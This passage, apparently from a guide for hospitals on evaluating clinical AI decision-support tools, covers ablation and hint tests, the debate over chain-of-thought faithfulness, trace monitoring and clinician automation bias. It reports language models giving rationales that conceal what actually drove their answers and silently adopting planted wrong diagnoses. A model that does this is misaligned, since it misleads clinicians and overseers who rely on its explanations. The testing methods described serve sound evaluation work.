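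The same thing can happen when the two pieces of evidence are different. Suppose two tools both list the woman's low blood pressure and raised lactate as the reasons for their sepsis warning. Tool A warns of sepsis if a patient has a fever and at least one of those findings. Tool B warns of sepsis for anyone with a fever.

| Removed from her chart | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sepsis | Sepsis |
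| Lactate | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| Blood pressure | Sepsis | Sepsis |
| Both | No sepsis | Sepsis |

If testers remove one finding at a time, both tools score 0 out of 2. Testers must remove both findings together to see that Tool A used the evidence it cited and Tool B didn't. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such interactions and so gives a lower bound. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant cues may have remained in their questions.

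Five cited findings can be removed in 31 different combinations, which is too many to test on every chart. Removing all the cited findings and then restoring them one at a time takes fewer tests. If the output stays the same with all of them removed, the uncited evidence was enough to produce it.

Testers also have to decide how to remove a value. A blank lactate field implies that lactate wasn't measured, while a normal value is evidence against sepsis. If a note still contains "lactate 4", emptying the field doesn't remove that information from the input.

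Erratic answers cause the opposite error by making cited evidence look more important than it was. Bolla and colleagues ran each question ten times and found that OpenBioLLM-8B gave its most common answer in 73% of runs on average. If its answers were equally variable in the ablation test, at least 27% of them would have changed with nothing removed, and 28% changed in the test. For MedGemma-27B, the same calculation gives a minimum of 4%, but 23% changed in the test, so more of its result probably reflects the missing evidence.

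Bolla and colleagues suggest that the gap between right and wrong answers arises because models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Another possible explanation is that easy questions often contain several clues to the right answer, so removing one has little effect, while wrong answers may be less stable and change with any edit to the question. The study's data fit this explanation too. The more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its cited concepts appeared to matter (a correlation of −0.466).

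Redundancy lowers the published shares and instability raises them, so neither 10% nor 23.3% is an estimate of how many stated reasons are genuine. A hospital running its own ablation test can partly correct for instability by rerunning unaltered charts for comparison. If 15% of answers change with nothing removed and 25% change after a removal, the removal accounts for about 10 percentage points.

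### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

When a question changes and a model's answer doesn't, the answer may still hold or the model may have ignored the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tried to tell these apart by checking whether the written reasoning mentioned the change. They altered patients' ages or sexes, reversed negations, and swapped words such as "mild" and "severe". Across 11 open models, most of them small, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. In one such case, they changed a question about acute mountain sickness to chronic mountain sickness, but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and kept its answer.

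That is a clear failure, but not every case in the 72.9% is. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good rationale might also leave out the patient's age if age made no difference. Meditron-7B had the best figure, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly and changed its answers more than any other model, so instability probably helped its score.

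Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning. They cut it short, deleted a step or changed a key word, then had the models continue from the edited text. Accuracy hardly changed. However, the models still had the question and may have solved it again. The result shows that they could answer about as accurately without the original steps, but not whether those steps shaped the original answers.

The study included three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers had no access to the models' full reasoning and could examine only how their answers changed.

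Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested a newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open models. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong option, and in another it asserted without evidence that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented evidence and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. The 49% is lower than ChatGPT-5's 74% in the earlier study, but the questions and hints were different, so the drop doesn't measure progress.

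In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's responses also didn't mention the assertion, and 61% of those responses adopted the wrong answer. The share of wrong choices rose by 71 percentage points when the assertion came from an authority and by 53 when it had no stated source, but by only 4 when it came from the patient. Giving little weight to patients' assertions protects against their mistakes, but such a model might also give too little weight to a patient who correctly says she is allergic to penicillin.

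The two open models mentioned the misleading sentence much more often in their reasoning traces, the working text that a model writes before its response. The traces mentioned it 81% to 98% of the time. A second model that monitored an open model's trace, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It never caught more than 32% from responses alone. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold full traces, so a hospital that can choose between products has a reason to prefer one that gives the hospital's safety team access to them.

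### The dispute over written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes on the way to an answer. Barez and colleagues argue that this text cannot serve as an explanation without further checks. In their view, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, but it doesn't have to report every internal computation. By their estimate, 14 of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample (40%) skipped these checks and relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked.

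Their most direct critics, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a language model carries out many computations at once, so any readable explanation has to leave things out. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. They tested this mainly with three small models on general questions. When a hint had switched a model's answer to the hinted one, the explanation omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But when the researchers replaced such explanations with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. Those explanations had therefore contributed something to the answer.

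Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try each question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions, while the other two did so on fewer than 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or in computer code. They take the improvement from repeated attempts as evidence that much of the reasoning that appears unfaithful is only incomplete.

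This is less reassuring for a hospital than it sounds, because a physician reads only one explanation. A model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its explanations will still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time.

The two sides also differ over redundancy. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answered 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. They count such a step as causally irrelevant. By that standard, the woman's raised lactate would be irrelevant to Tool A, even though Tool A reports no sepsis when both findings are removed. The standard seems too strict because it treats having a backup reason the same as ignoring the first.

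Experiments that transfer reasoning from one question to another support a middle position. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which an open model had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it. They attached the opening part of each trace to the same question without the misleading sentence and let the model finish. The wrong answer became more likely than not after about a third of a typical trace if the sentence had contained invented evidence, and after nearly three-quarters if it had been a bare assertion. The reasoning text therefore passed on the influence of the misleading sentence, but a clinician reading it would have had no way to know where that influence came from.

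The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and they recommend using several kinds of test. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness and that models may depend more on their written steps when a task is hard. An explanation that omits the decisive influence on the output misleads its reader, which matters more to a hospital than whether a researcher would call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

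### Whether faithfulness matters when the reasons are good

If the stated reasons are true and justify the treatment, how the software reached its answer may not matter. The woman's fever, low blood pressure and raised lactate are good grounds for treating sepsis even if a tool reported sepsis for some other reason. Her physician can verify them, which is roughly what FDA's independent-review criterion requires. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation still helps the doctor check the diagnosis. People also often give reasons that didn't drive their decisions.

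A related argument is that explanations distract from better evidence. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. It argues that current methods can't reliably explain decisions about individual patients and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make these tools safe. Physicians already prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

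Validation measures how a tool performed on the test patients, and an unfaithful rationale can hide the reason it will fail on others. Imagine a diagnostic tool that always copies the diagnosis from the latest note and then writes a rationale to fit. If the latest note is right in 95% of charts, the tool scores 95%, but it is wrong whenever the note is wrong, which is when a second opinion would have been useful. A validation study could find this by analyzing patients with a wrong earlier diagnosis separately, but someone would first have to suspect that earlier diagnoses mattered, and nothing in the rationales would suggest that they did.

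Improper influences can stay hidden in the same way. A tool might recommend less treatment for uninsured patients while citing only clinical findings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests for such effects by prefacing the same case with different demographic descriptions. Testers have to choose the descriptions carefully, since a different age or sex can justify a different diagnosis, but insurance status shouldn't affect it.

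Ghassemi and her co-authors are right to put performance ahead of explanation. A faithful explanation is no reason to buy an inaccurate tool, and a hospital with time for only one kind of test should measure performance on its own patients. The hospital also needs to know which inputs drive the output, and ablation and hint tests can provide this even if it decides never to show clinicians the rationale.

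### Planting a wrong diagnosis in the notes

A hospital can run a realistic hint test without access to the model's internals. A colleague's mistaken diagnosis is a common source of misleading cues in real records. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that clinicians can copy such an error from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

The test needs a copy of the tool and perhaps 40 invented or de-identified charts. Two clinicians first confirm that each chart contains enough evidence to identify the right diagnosis and reject the planted one. Without that step, the tool might be right to give weight to the earlier note. Staff then prepare several versions of each chart:

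- The control version has an extra note of similar length about something irrelevant.
- The assertion version has an earlier note that names the wrong diagnosis without giving a reason. For the woman, it might read "Impression: dehydration after gastroenteritis."
- Two evidence versions add a finding that supports the wrong diagnosis, weakly in one and strongly in the other.

The evidence versions follow the design of *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), which inserted matched weak and strong findings into 1,050 cases, either early in the case, just before the decisive evidence, or just after it. A hospital could vary the position of its planted note in the same way and attribute the wrong diagnosis to a senior physician in some charts and to the patient in others.

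Staff run each version ten times and record whether the tool adopts the planted diagnosis and whether its rationale mentions the earlier note. If the wrong diagnosis appears in 8 of 400 control runs (2%) and 128 of 400 assertion runs (32%), the planted note raised the rate of that diagnosis by about 30 percentage points. If the rationale mentions the note in 40 of those 128 runs, the physician would have no sign in the other 88 of where the diagnosis came from.

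| Diagnosis in the output | What the rationale does | What it means for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Mentions the earlier diagnosis and gives sound grounds for rejecting it | The best result |
| Right | Doesn't mention it | Safe in this chart, though the physician may not learn that the note is wrong |
| Planted | Mentions the earlier diagnosis | Unsafe, but the physician knows what to check |
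| Planted | Cites only symptoms and test results | Unsafe, and the rationale conceals the cause |

The last result would be especially hard to notice in the woman's case. Low blood pressure and raised lactate can both occur in severe dehydration, so the tool could justify the wrong diagnosis using only true facts from her chart.

A mention also has to be prominent enough to help. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of patients' health questions, physicians examined ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption. In three, the correction made up 5% or less of the text. Graders should therefore record whether a busy physician would notice the mention.

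If the hospital uses one model to summarise notes and another to give advice, testers should plant the diagnosis in the original notes and run both models in sequence. Testing the advice model alone would miss errors that reach it through the summaries. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added unconfirmed diagnoses to notes, and all six models they tested carried some of them into their summaries. The summaries almost always described the diagnoses as only possible, but standard quality scores didn't reveal that anything had changed.

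Testing 40 charts can reveal a serious weakness but can't rule one out. Even if the tool never adopts the planted diagnosis in the test, it could still do so in up to about 7% of similar charts. Running each chart ten times doesn't lower that figure much, because the runs repeat the same 40 patients.

If the tool often adopts planted diagnoses, the hospital can ask the vendor to exclude earlier diagnoses from the input and then repeat the test. Excluding them may also remove useful history, so staff would have to measure the tool's ordinary performance again. If the vendor can't make the change, the hospital could limit the tool to new patients with no earlier notes, or leave the diagnostic function off.

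## How explanations affect clinicians' decisions to accept or override

A wrong recommendation harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, so a hospital also needs to know how often its clinicians would catch one. Automation bias leads clinicians to accept advice they should have rejected, as when a physician orders piperacillin-tazobactam because the screen wrongly shows "no known allergies." Clinicians can also dismiss correct advice, as when a physician ignores a correct sepsis warning after a week of false alarms.

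In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. In 171 of those decisions, the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, and physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 (64%). In another 48, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in the other 17, a loss that the overall accuracy figures don't show.

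### Early experiments with wrong predictions

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

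In 2022, many people expected explanations to solve this problem. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was causing each patient's respiratory failure. They saw two written cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

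| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

When the model's predictions were biased, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so chance could account for the difference. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's explanations highlighted parts of the chest X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model. When clinicians saw biased predictions without explanations, most of the accuracy they lost came from diagnosing illnesses the patients didn't have.

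### Wrong advice from language models

A written rationale gives a clinician more to check than a coloured patch does, so it might work better, but it might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

Language models' errors affect even trained physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and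 their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since some physicians never looked at the advice and half of the altered group's recommendations were sound, the averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a physician who reads it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also didn't compare advice with and without explanations.

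*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and left the model's mistakes in. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. Where a cell has two figures, one is for correct explanations and the other is for incorrect ones.

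| GPT-4 output | Matched a correct diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81.2% or 90.1% | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 75.0% or 87.7% | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% or 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures support this in comparison with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, but not with those who saw a single diagnosis, who accepted wrong answers about as often as those who saw the reasoning. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often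 when the step-by-step reasoning was flawed (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which is hard to explain if they were examining the reasoning closely.

Some of the gain came from better advice, as GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item was counted. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant advantage in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The figures for wrong diagnoses also rest on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats.

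Cited sources seem to carry a larger risk. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the software's answer, regardless of whether they agreed with that answer. When physicians had been wrong and the software right, they switched to the correct answer in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) if they thought a source supported it and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they didn't. But when physicians had been right and the software wrong, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if they thought a source supported the software's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't.

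The researchers didn't randomly assign citations, so this doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, other work also suggests that explanations can influence physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased output markedly reduced physicians' gains from AI, and that adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore those gains.

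Overall, explanations have helped clinicians accept correct advice more than they have helped them catch wrong advice. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a displayed explanation as a safeguard until it has tested the explanation with its own staff.

### Time pressure, workload, confidence and order

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, participants relied more on the software under time pressure, and wrong advice seemed to do more damage. But the software also appeared to reduce the overall drop in performance caused by time pressure. An emergency physician with four minutes to decide may therefore benefit more from good advice than a colleague with an hour, but may also be less likely to notice bad advice.

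Workload probably affects these decisions partly because checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify. Opening one allergy entry takes seconds, but verifying a summary of 40 notes could take longer than writing the summary. Pan and colleagues warn that such checking also takes attention away from the physician's own reasoning. A heavy workload can also encourage clinicians to dismiss correct output. If six of every seven sepsis alerts are false, a busy nurse who dismisses them all will usually be right but will miss every real case.

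Displayed confidence scores can also cause either mistake. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) describes a breast cancer experiment in which high confidence scores increased clinicians' trust but led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses. Low scores reduced trust and slowed decisions.

Evidence is mixed on whether diagnostic suggestions help more before or after physicians form their own hypothesis. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them beforehand but did little afterwards. But *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources as both a first and a second opinion. An early suggestion can bring to mind an illness that the physician would have missed, or fix attention on the wrong one. Most of the randomised evidence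 comes from fixed written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, whereas in a real consultation the physician is still gathering facts when the advice arrives.

### The study in which overrides fell from 87.64% to 33.29%

Yu and colleagues report that their scoring framework reduced "clinician override rates" from 87.64% to 33.29%, but no clinician accepted or rejected anything in the study. The reduction is therefore not evidence that showing confidence and clear explanations makes physicians trust AI, though a vendor could easily present it that way.

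The researchers used 6,689 archived cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital, dating from 2001 to 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, produced a diagnosis for each case and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its own explanation. A formula then computed a score:

score = (w₁ × confidence) + (w₂ × similarity) + (w₃ × length)

Similarity measures how closely the wording of the model's diagnosis matches the diagnosis recorded in the chart. Diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters score higher on length. If the score fell below a threshold, the researchers counted the case as an override. The weights and the threshold depended on the model's own rating of how clear its explanation was.

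Suppose the model's diagnosis scores 0.8 for confidence, 1 for length and only 0.2 for similarity to the recorded diagnosis, where 1 would be a perfect match. The outcome depends on the model's rating of its own explanation:

| Self-rated clarity | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.66 | 0.55 | Accepted |
| Moderate | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 | 0.65 | Overridden |
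| Low | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.52 | 0.70 | Overridden |

The quality of the diagnosis is the same in all three rows. The formula therefore partly produces the reported link between clearer explanations and fewer overrides, as well as the link with confidence. The override rate fell from 87.64% because of adjustments to the settings and refinements to the model. Setting every threshold to zero would have reduced it to 0%.

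Clinicians also couldn't use the formula at the bedside in this form, because it needs the recorded diagnosis, which a new patient doesn't have yet. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the data were retrospective and the clarity ratings came from the model, and they plan to compare the results with physicians' decisions. They don't report how many of the accepted diagnoses were correct.

Even with real clinicians, a lower override rate could mean better or worse decisions, so interpreting it requires judging which recommendations were right. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and clinicians override 20, including all 10 wrong ones. If a redesigned screen cuts overrides to 10 and clinicians still override every wrong recommendation, decisions have improved. If clinicians instead override 10 correct recommendations and accept all the wrong ones, the override rate is the same,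 but 10 patients are at risk.

### A test with planted errors

Before putting a decision support tool into use, a hospital can test how explanations affect clinicians' decisions by giving them simulated cases in which it knows which recommendations are wrong. It needs to measure both the share of wrong recommendations clinicians catch and the share of correct ones they reject.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes that the tool made in the silent trial or the earlier tests. One case could be the woman with the penicillin allergy. Each case needs a second version with correct advice, so that staff can compare how clinicians respond to correct and incorrect advice about the same patient. Clinicians should know that some advice may be wrong, but not how much or where. They should work on the real screen with a realistic time limit. They should also do a few cases without the tool, because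 physicians make some of the same mistakes unaided.

Graders score each part of a recommendation separately. If the recommendation correctly diagnoses sepsis but wrongly suggests penicillin, a physician who rejects both has caught one error and made another. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, the graders shouldn't know which version the clinician saw.

To test the rationale itself, the hospital can randomly assign clinicians to see the advice with or without it. Suppose each group has 20 clinicians, and each clinician sees four wrong and eight correct recommendations. The results might look like this:

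| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 56 of 80 (70%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 32 of 160 (20%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| All overrides | 88 of 240 (37%) | 64 of 240 (27%) |

At these rates, if 5% of the tool's recommendations were wrong in practice, clinicians would accept 15 wrong recommendations out of every 1,000 the tool made without the rationale and 20 with it. They would reject 190 correct ones without it and 95 with it. The rationale would be worth having in a tool that suggests follow-up appointments. But if a tool can recommend a penicillin to someone with a history of anaphylaxis, five more accepted errors could matter more than 95 fewer needless rejections.

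A test of this size can reveal large problems but is poorly suited to finding small differences. With 80 decisions per group, chance could easily produce the gap between 70% and 60%. The results also depend on the cases chosen, so the committee should look at each planted error separately. Clinicians may be more suspicious during the test than on a ward because a third of the advice is wrong and they are being watched. The measured catch rate is therefore probably higher than it would be on a ward.

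The hospital can also test how clinicians use explanations by showing them good advice with a deliberately bad explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers kept the tool's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the listed factors and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be plausible, and the clinicians weren't told about the shuffling. If clinicians accept a recommendation as readily with nonsensical reasons as with real ones, they aren't using the reasons to check it.

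If many clinicians miss the planted penicillin error, the hospital can't rely on their review to make the antibiotic advice safe. An ordinary allergy alert wouldn't help this woman either, because it relies on the same blank allergy list. Before the first dose, someone would need to ask her or her family about allergies, or a pharmacist would need to read her old notes. If the hospital can't arrange that, it should leave the function off.

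### What can be changed on the screen

Physicians who record their own answer before seeing the tool's have something to compare it with. This isn't enough by itself, since physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether answering first reduced this loss. Answering first also takes time and may lose the benefit of an early suggestion. It seems reasonable for a scan that can wait an hour, but in suspected sepsis it shouldn't delay the warning. At most, the physician could select an antibiotic before the tool displays its own choice.

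The best direct evidence on showing uncertainty to physicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this group saw a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light, based on ratings averaged across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

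This is encouraging, but the trial tested the accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which one helped. The reported result is also a single average score, which doesn't show how often physicians rejected correct advice. Running three more models costs money, and they may make the same mistakes. If all three read the woman's blank allergy list, the light could be green for a drug that is dangerous to her. Before showing any such signal, the hospital should check on local cases whether green recommendations are right more often than red ones, and by how much.

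**Withholding doubtful output.** Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong can prevent some of the errors caused by showing them, but clinicians may then undertreat patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states who treated patients with respiratory failure. For predictions the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw the predictions. When the screen instead stated that the model deferred to the clinician, accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed. The effect was strongest among clinicians who hadn't used AI in practice before.

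Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the illness was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In sepsis, that mistake could be fatal. The experiment also tested withholding under favorable conditions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A tool in real use has to estimate when its predictions are wrong, and language models are often poor at this. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research in which they often gave an answer even when they could abstain.

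That paper also distinguishes between deferring to a clinician and asking for the missing information. For the woman, a message such as "Suspected sepsis. No antibiotic suggested until someone confirms her allergies" would keep the urgent warning and show the physician what information is missing. The hospital would still need to test whether this message delays the first antibiotic dose.

Pan and colleagues suggest reserving forced pauses for high-risk decisions, using less intrusive cues elsewhere, and designing sign-off screens so that clinicians write something specific to the case instead of a stock phrase. The proposal has no trial results, but it fits the finding that people defer more when checking is hard. Confirming one fact, with a link to the old notes, takes a physician much less effort than verifying the whole rationale.

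### Keeping the ability to override

All these remedies depend on the clinician being able to reach a sound decision without the tool. A physician who seldom chooses an antibiotic unaided may no longer notice when a recommended one is wrong, and will struggle when the tool gives no advice or stops working. Pan and colleagues list this loss of skill as a risk. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about trainees who accept a model's answer before forming their own. The warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

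A hospital can check for a decline in clinicians' unaided accuracy by repeating the unaided part of the planted-error test every year with new cases of similar difficulty. It should follow the same clinicians over time, because staff turnover alone may change the average. If their accuracy falls, the hospital can schedule regular practice without the tool. Trainees could get some of this practice on routine cases by writing down a diagnosis and treatment before opening the tool's advice, with a senior physician reviewing both.

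## What to record when a clinician agrees or disagrees

The override record has to preserve what the clinician saw at the time as well as what they did. On a ward, unlike in a planted-error test, the hospital does not know in advance which recommendations are wrong. A reviewer may have to work that out weeks later, after staff have corrected the chart and the vendor has updated the tool.

### The fields of an override record

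A full record for the woman with the penicillin allergy might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and visit | Her record number and emergency visit | To find out what happened to her afterwards |
| Tool and version | Tool version 4.2, with the versions of its language model, instructions and guideline library | To repeat the case on the same software |
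| Input data | Fever, blood pressure 84/50, heart rate 110, lactate 4, allergy list blank; today's triage note sent, older notes not sent | To tell a fault in the records from a fault in the tool |
| Output as displayed | "Suspected sepsis. Start piperacillin-tazobactam." | To judge the advice she nearly received |
| Reasoning as displayed | The full rationale, including "No known allergies" | To find false statements |
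| Whether seen | On the physician's screen at 14:03; rationale opened at 14:04 | To separate a decision from an unread message |
| Action on the diagnosis | Accepted | To credit the part that was right |
| Action on the drug | Changed to meropenem, ordered at 14:07 | To identify the part that was wrong |
| Reason | "Old note documents anaphylaxis after penicillin. Allergy list is blank." | To judge the decision on what the physician knew |
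| User and time of entry | Emergency physician; reason written at 15:10 | To know whom to ask, and that the reason came after treatment |

The log should record the software version because a language model's performance can change between releases, as Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*. The version number on the screen may not reflect every update, so the log should also identify the underlying model and its instructions.

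The log can store the values the tool received, since the chart may change later. If a nurse adds the penicillin allergy to the list at 14:20, after the tool has run, a reviewer who opens the chart the next day will see the allergy and may think the tool received it but failed to use it. For long notes, the log can store each note's identifier and version number instead of a copy, provided the hospital's record system keeps earlier versions.

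The log also has to store the displayed text, because a language model may write a different rationale when the case is rerun with the same input. A reviewer who reran the woman's case and got a harmless answer would learn little about what the physician saw.

As in the planted-error test, each part of a recommendation needs its own entry. Clinicians need to be able to accept, change, reject or defer each part, for example deferring while they wait for a test result or a pharmacist. The system should later prompt clinicians for a final decision, or the deferral will remain unresolved.

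### What silence means

Many recommendations get no explicit response. Suppose a tool makes 100 drug recommendations. In 55 cases, the physician orders the recommended drug, in 15 they order something else, and in 30 they do nothing that the system can connect to the recommendation. The acceptance rate is 85% if the hospital counts silence as agreement and 55% if it counts silence as rejection. Neither figure is right, because the 30 may include physicians who agreed but had already treated the patient, physicians who disagreed, and physicians who never saw the screen.

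The log should therefore store "no response" as a separate result and show how far the message got. It might have reached the record system without appearing on anyone's screen, or appeared without anyone opening it. Opening it doesn't prove that anyone read it either, since a nurse, for example, may have clicked on it to reach the medication chart underneath.

A matching order doesn't prove that the physician accepted the tool's recommendation. If the physician ordered an antibiotic at 14:01 and the tool recommended the same one at 14:03, the tool didn't influence the order. Someone who compares only the drug names would count this as an acceptance, so the log needs the exact times of the order and the recommendation, taken from synchronized clocks.

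### The clinical note, the audit log and the quality-review file

The record's contents belong in three places because people use them for different purposes.

The clinical note is for the people who treat the patient next. For the woman, it could read: "Suspected sepsis. Old note documents anaphylaxis after penicillin. Gave meropenem. Decision-support tool had recommended piperacillin-tazobactam, not given because of allergy." It doesn't need the software version or the full rationale. For surgical consent, Koliou and colleagues propose that the record identify a patient-specific output that a clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation. This is a reasonable test for other treatment decisions in which the tool played a material part.

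Pasting the whole rationale into the note would be risky because it would put "No known allergies" in her chart, where another clinician might copy it or another tool might use it as a fact. The physician should also correct the allergy list, since a sentence in today's note could be as hard to find next time as the old one was.

The audit log holds the exact inputs, displayed text, actions and times. Software should write it automatically, and any edit to an entry should leave a trace. Most record systems already keep a security log of who opened which chart, but that log won't show what the tool recommended or why the physician changed it.

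The quality-review file holds later judgements, such as whether the override was appropriate, why the allergy list was blank and who will fix it. Keeping these out of the chart lets reviewers discuss mistakes frankly and keeps a provisional theory from becoming part of the patient's history. US law can protect some patient-safety work from disclosure, but copying an original record into a protected file doesn't make the original confidential.

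### Whether AI output belongs in the legal medical record

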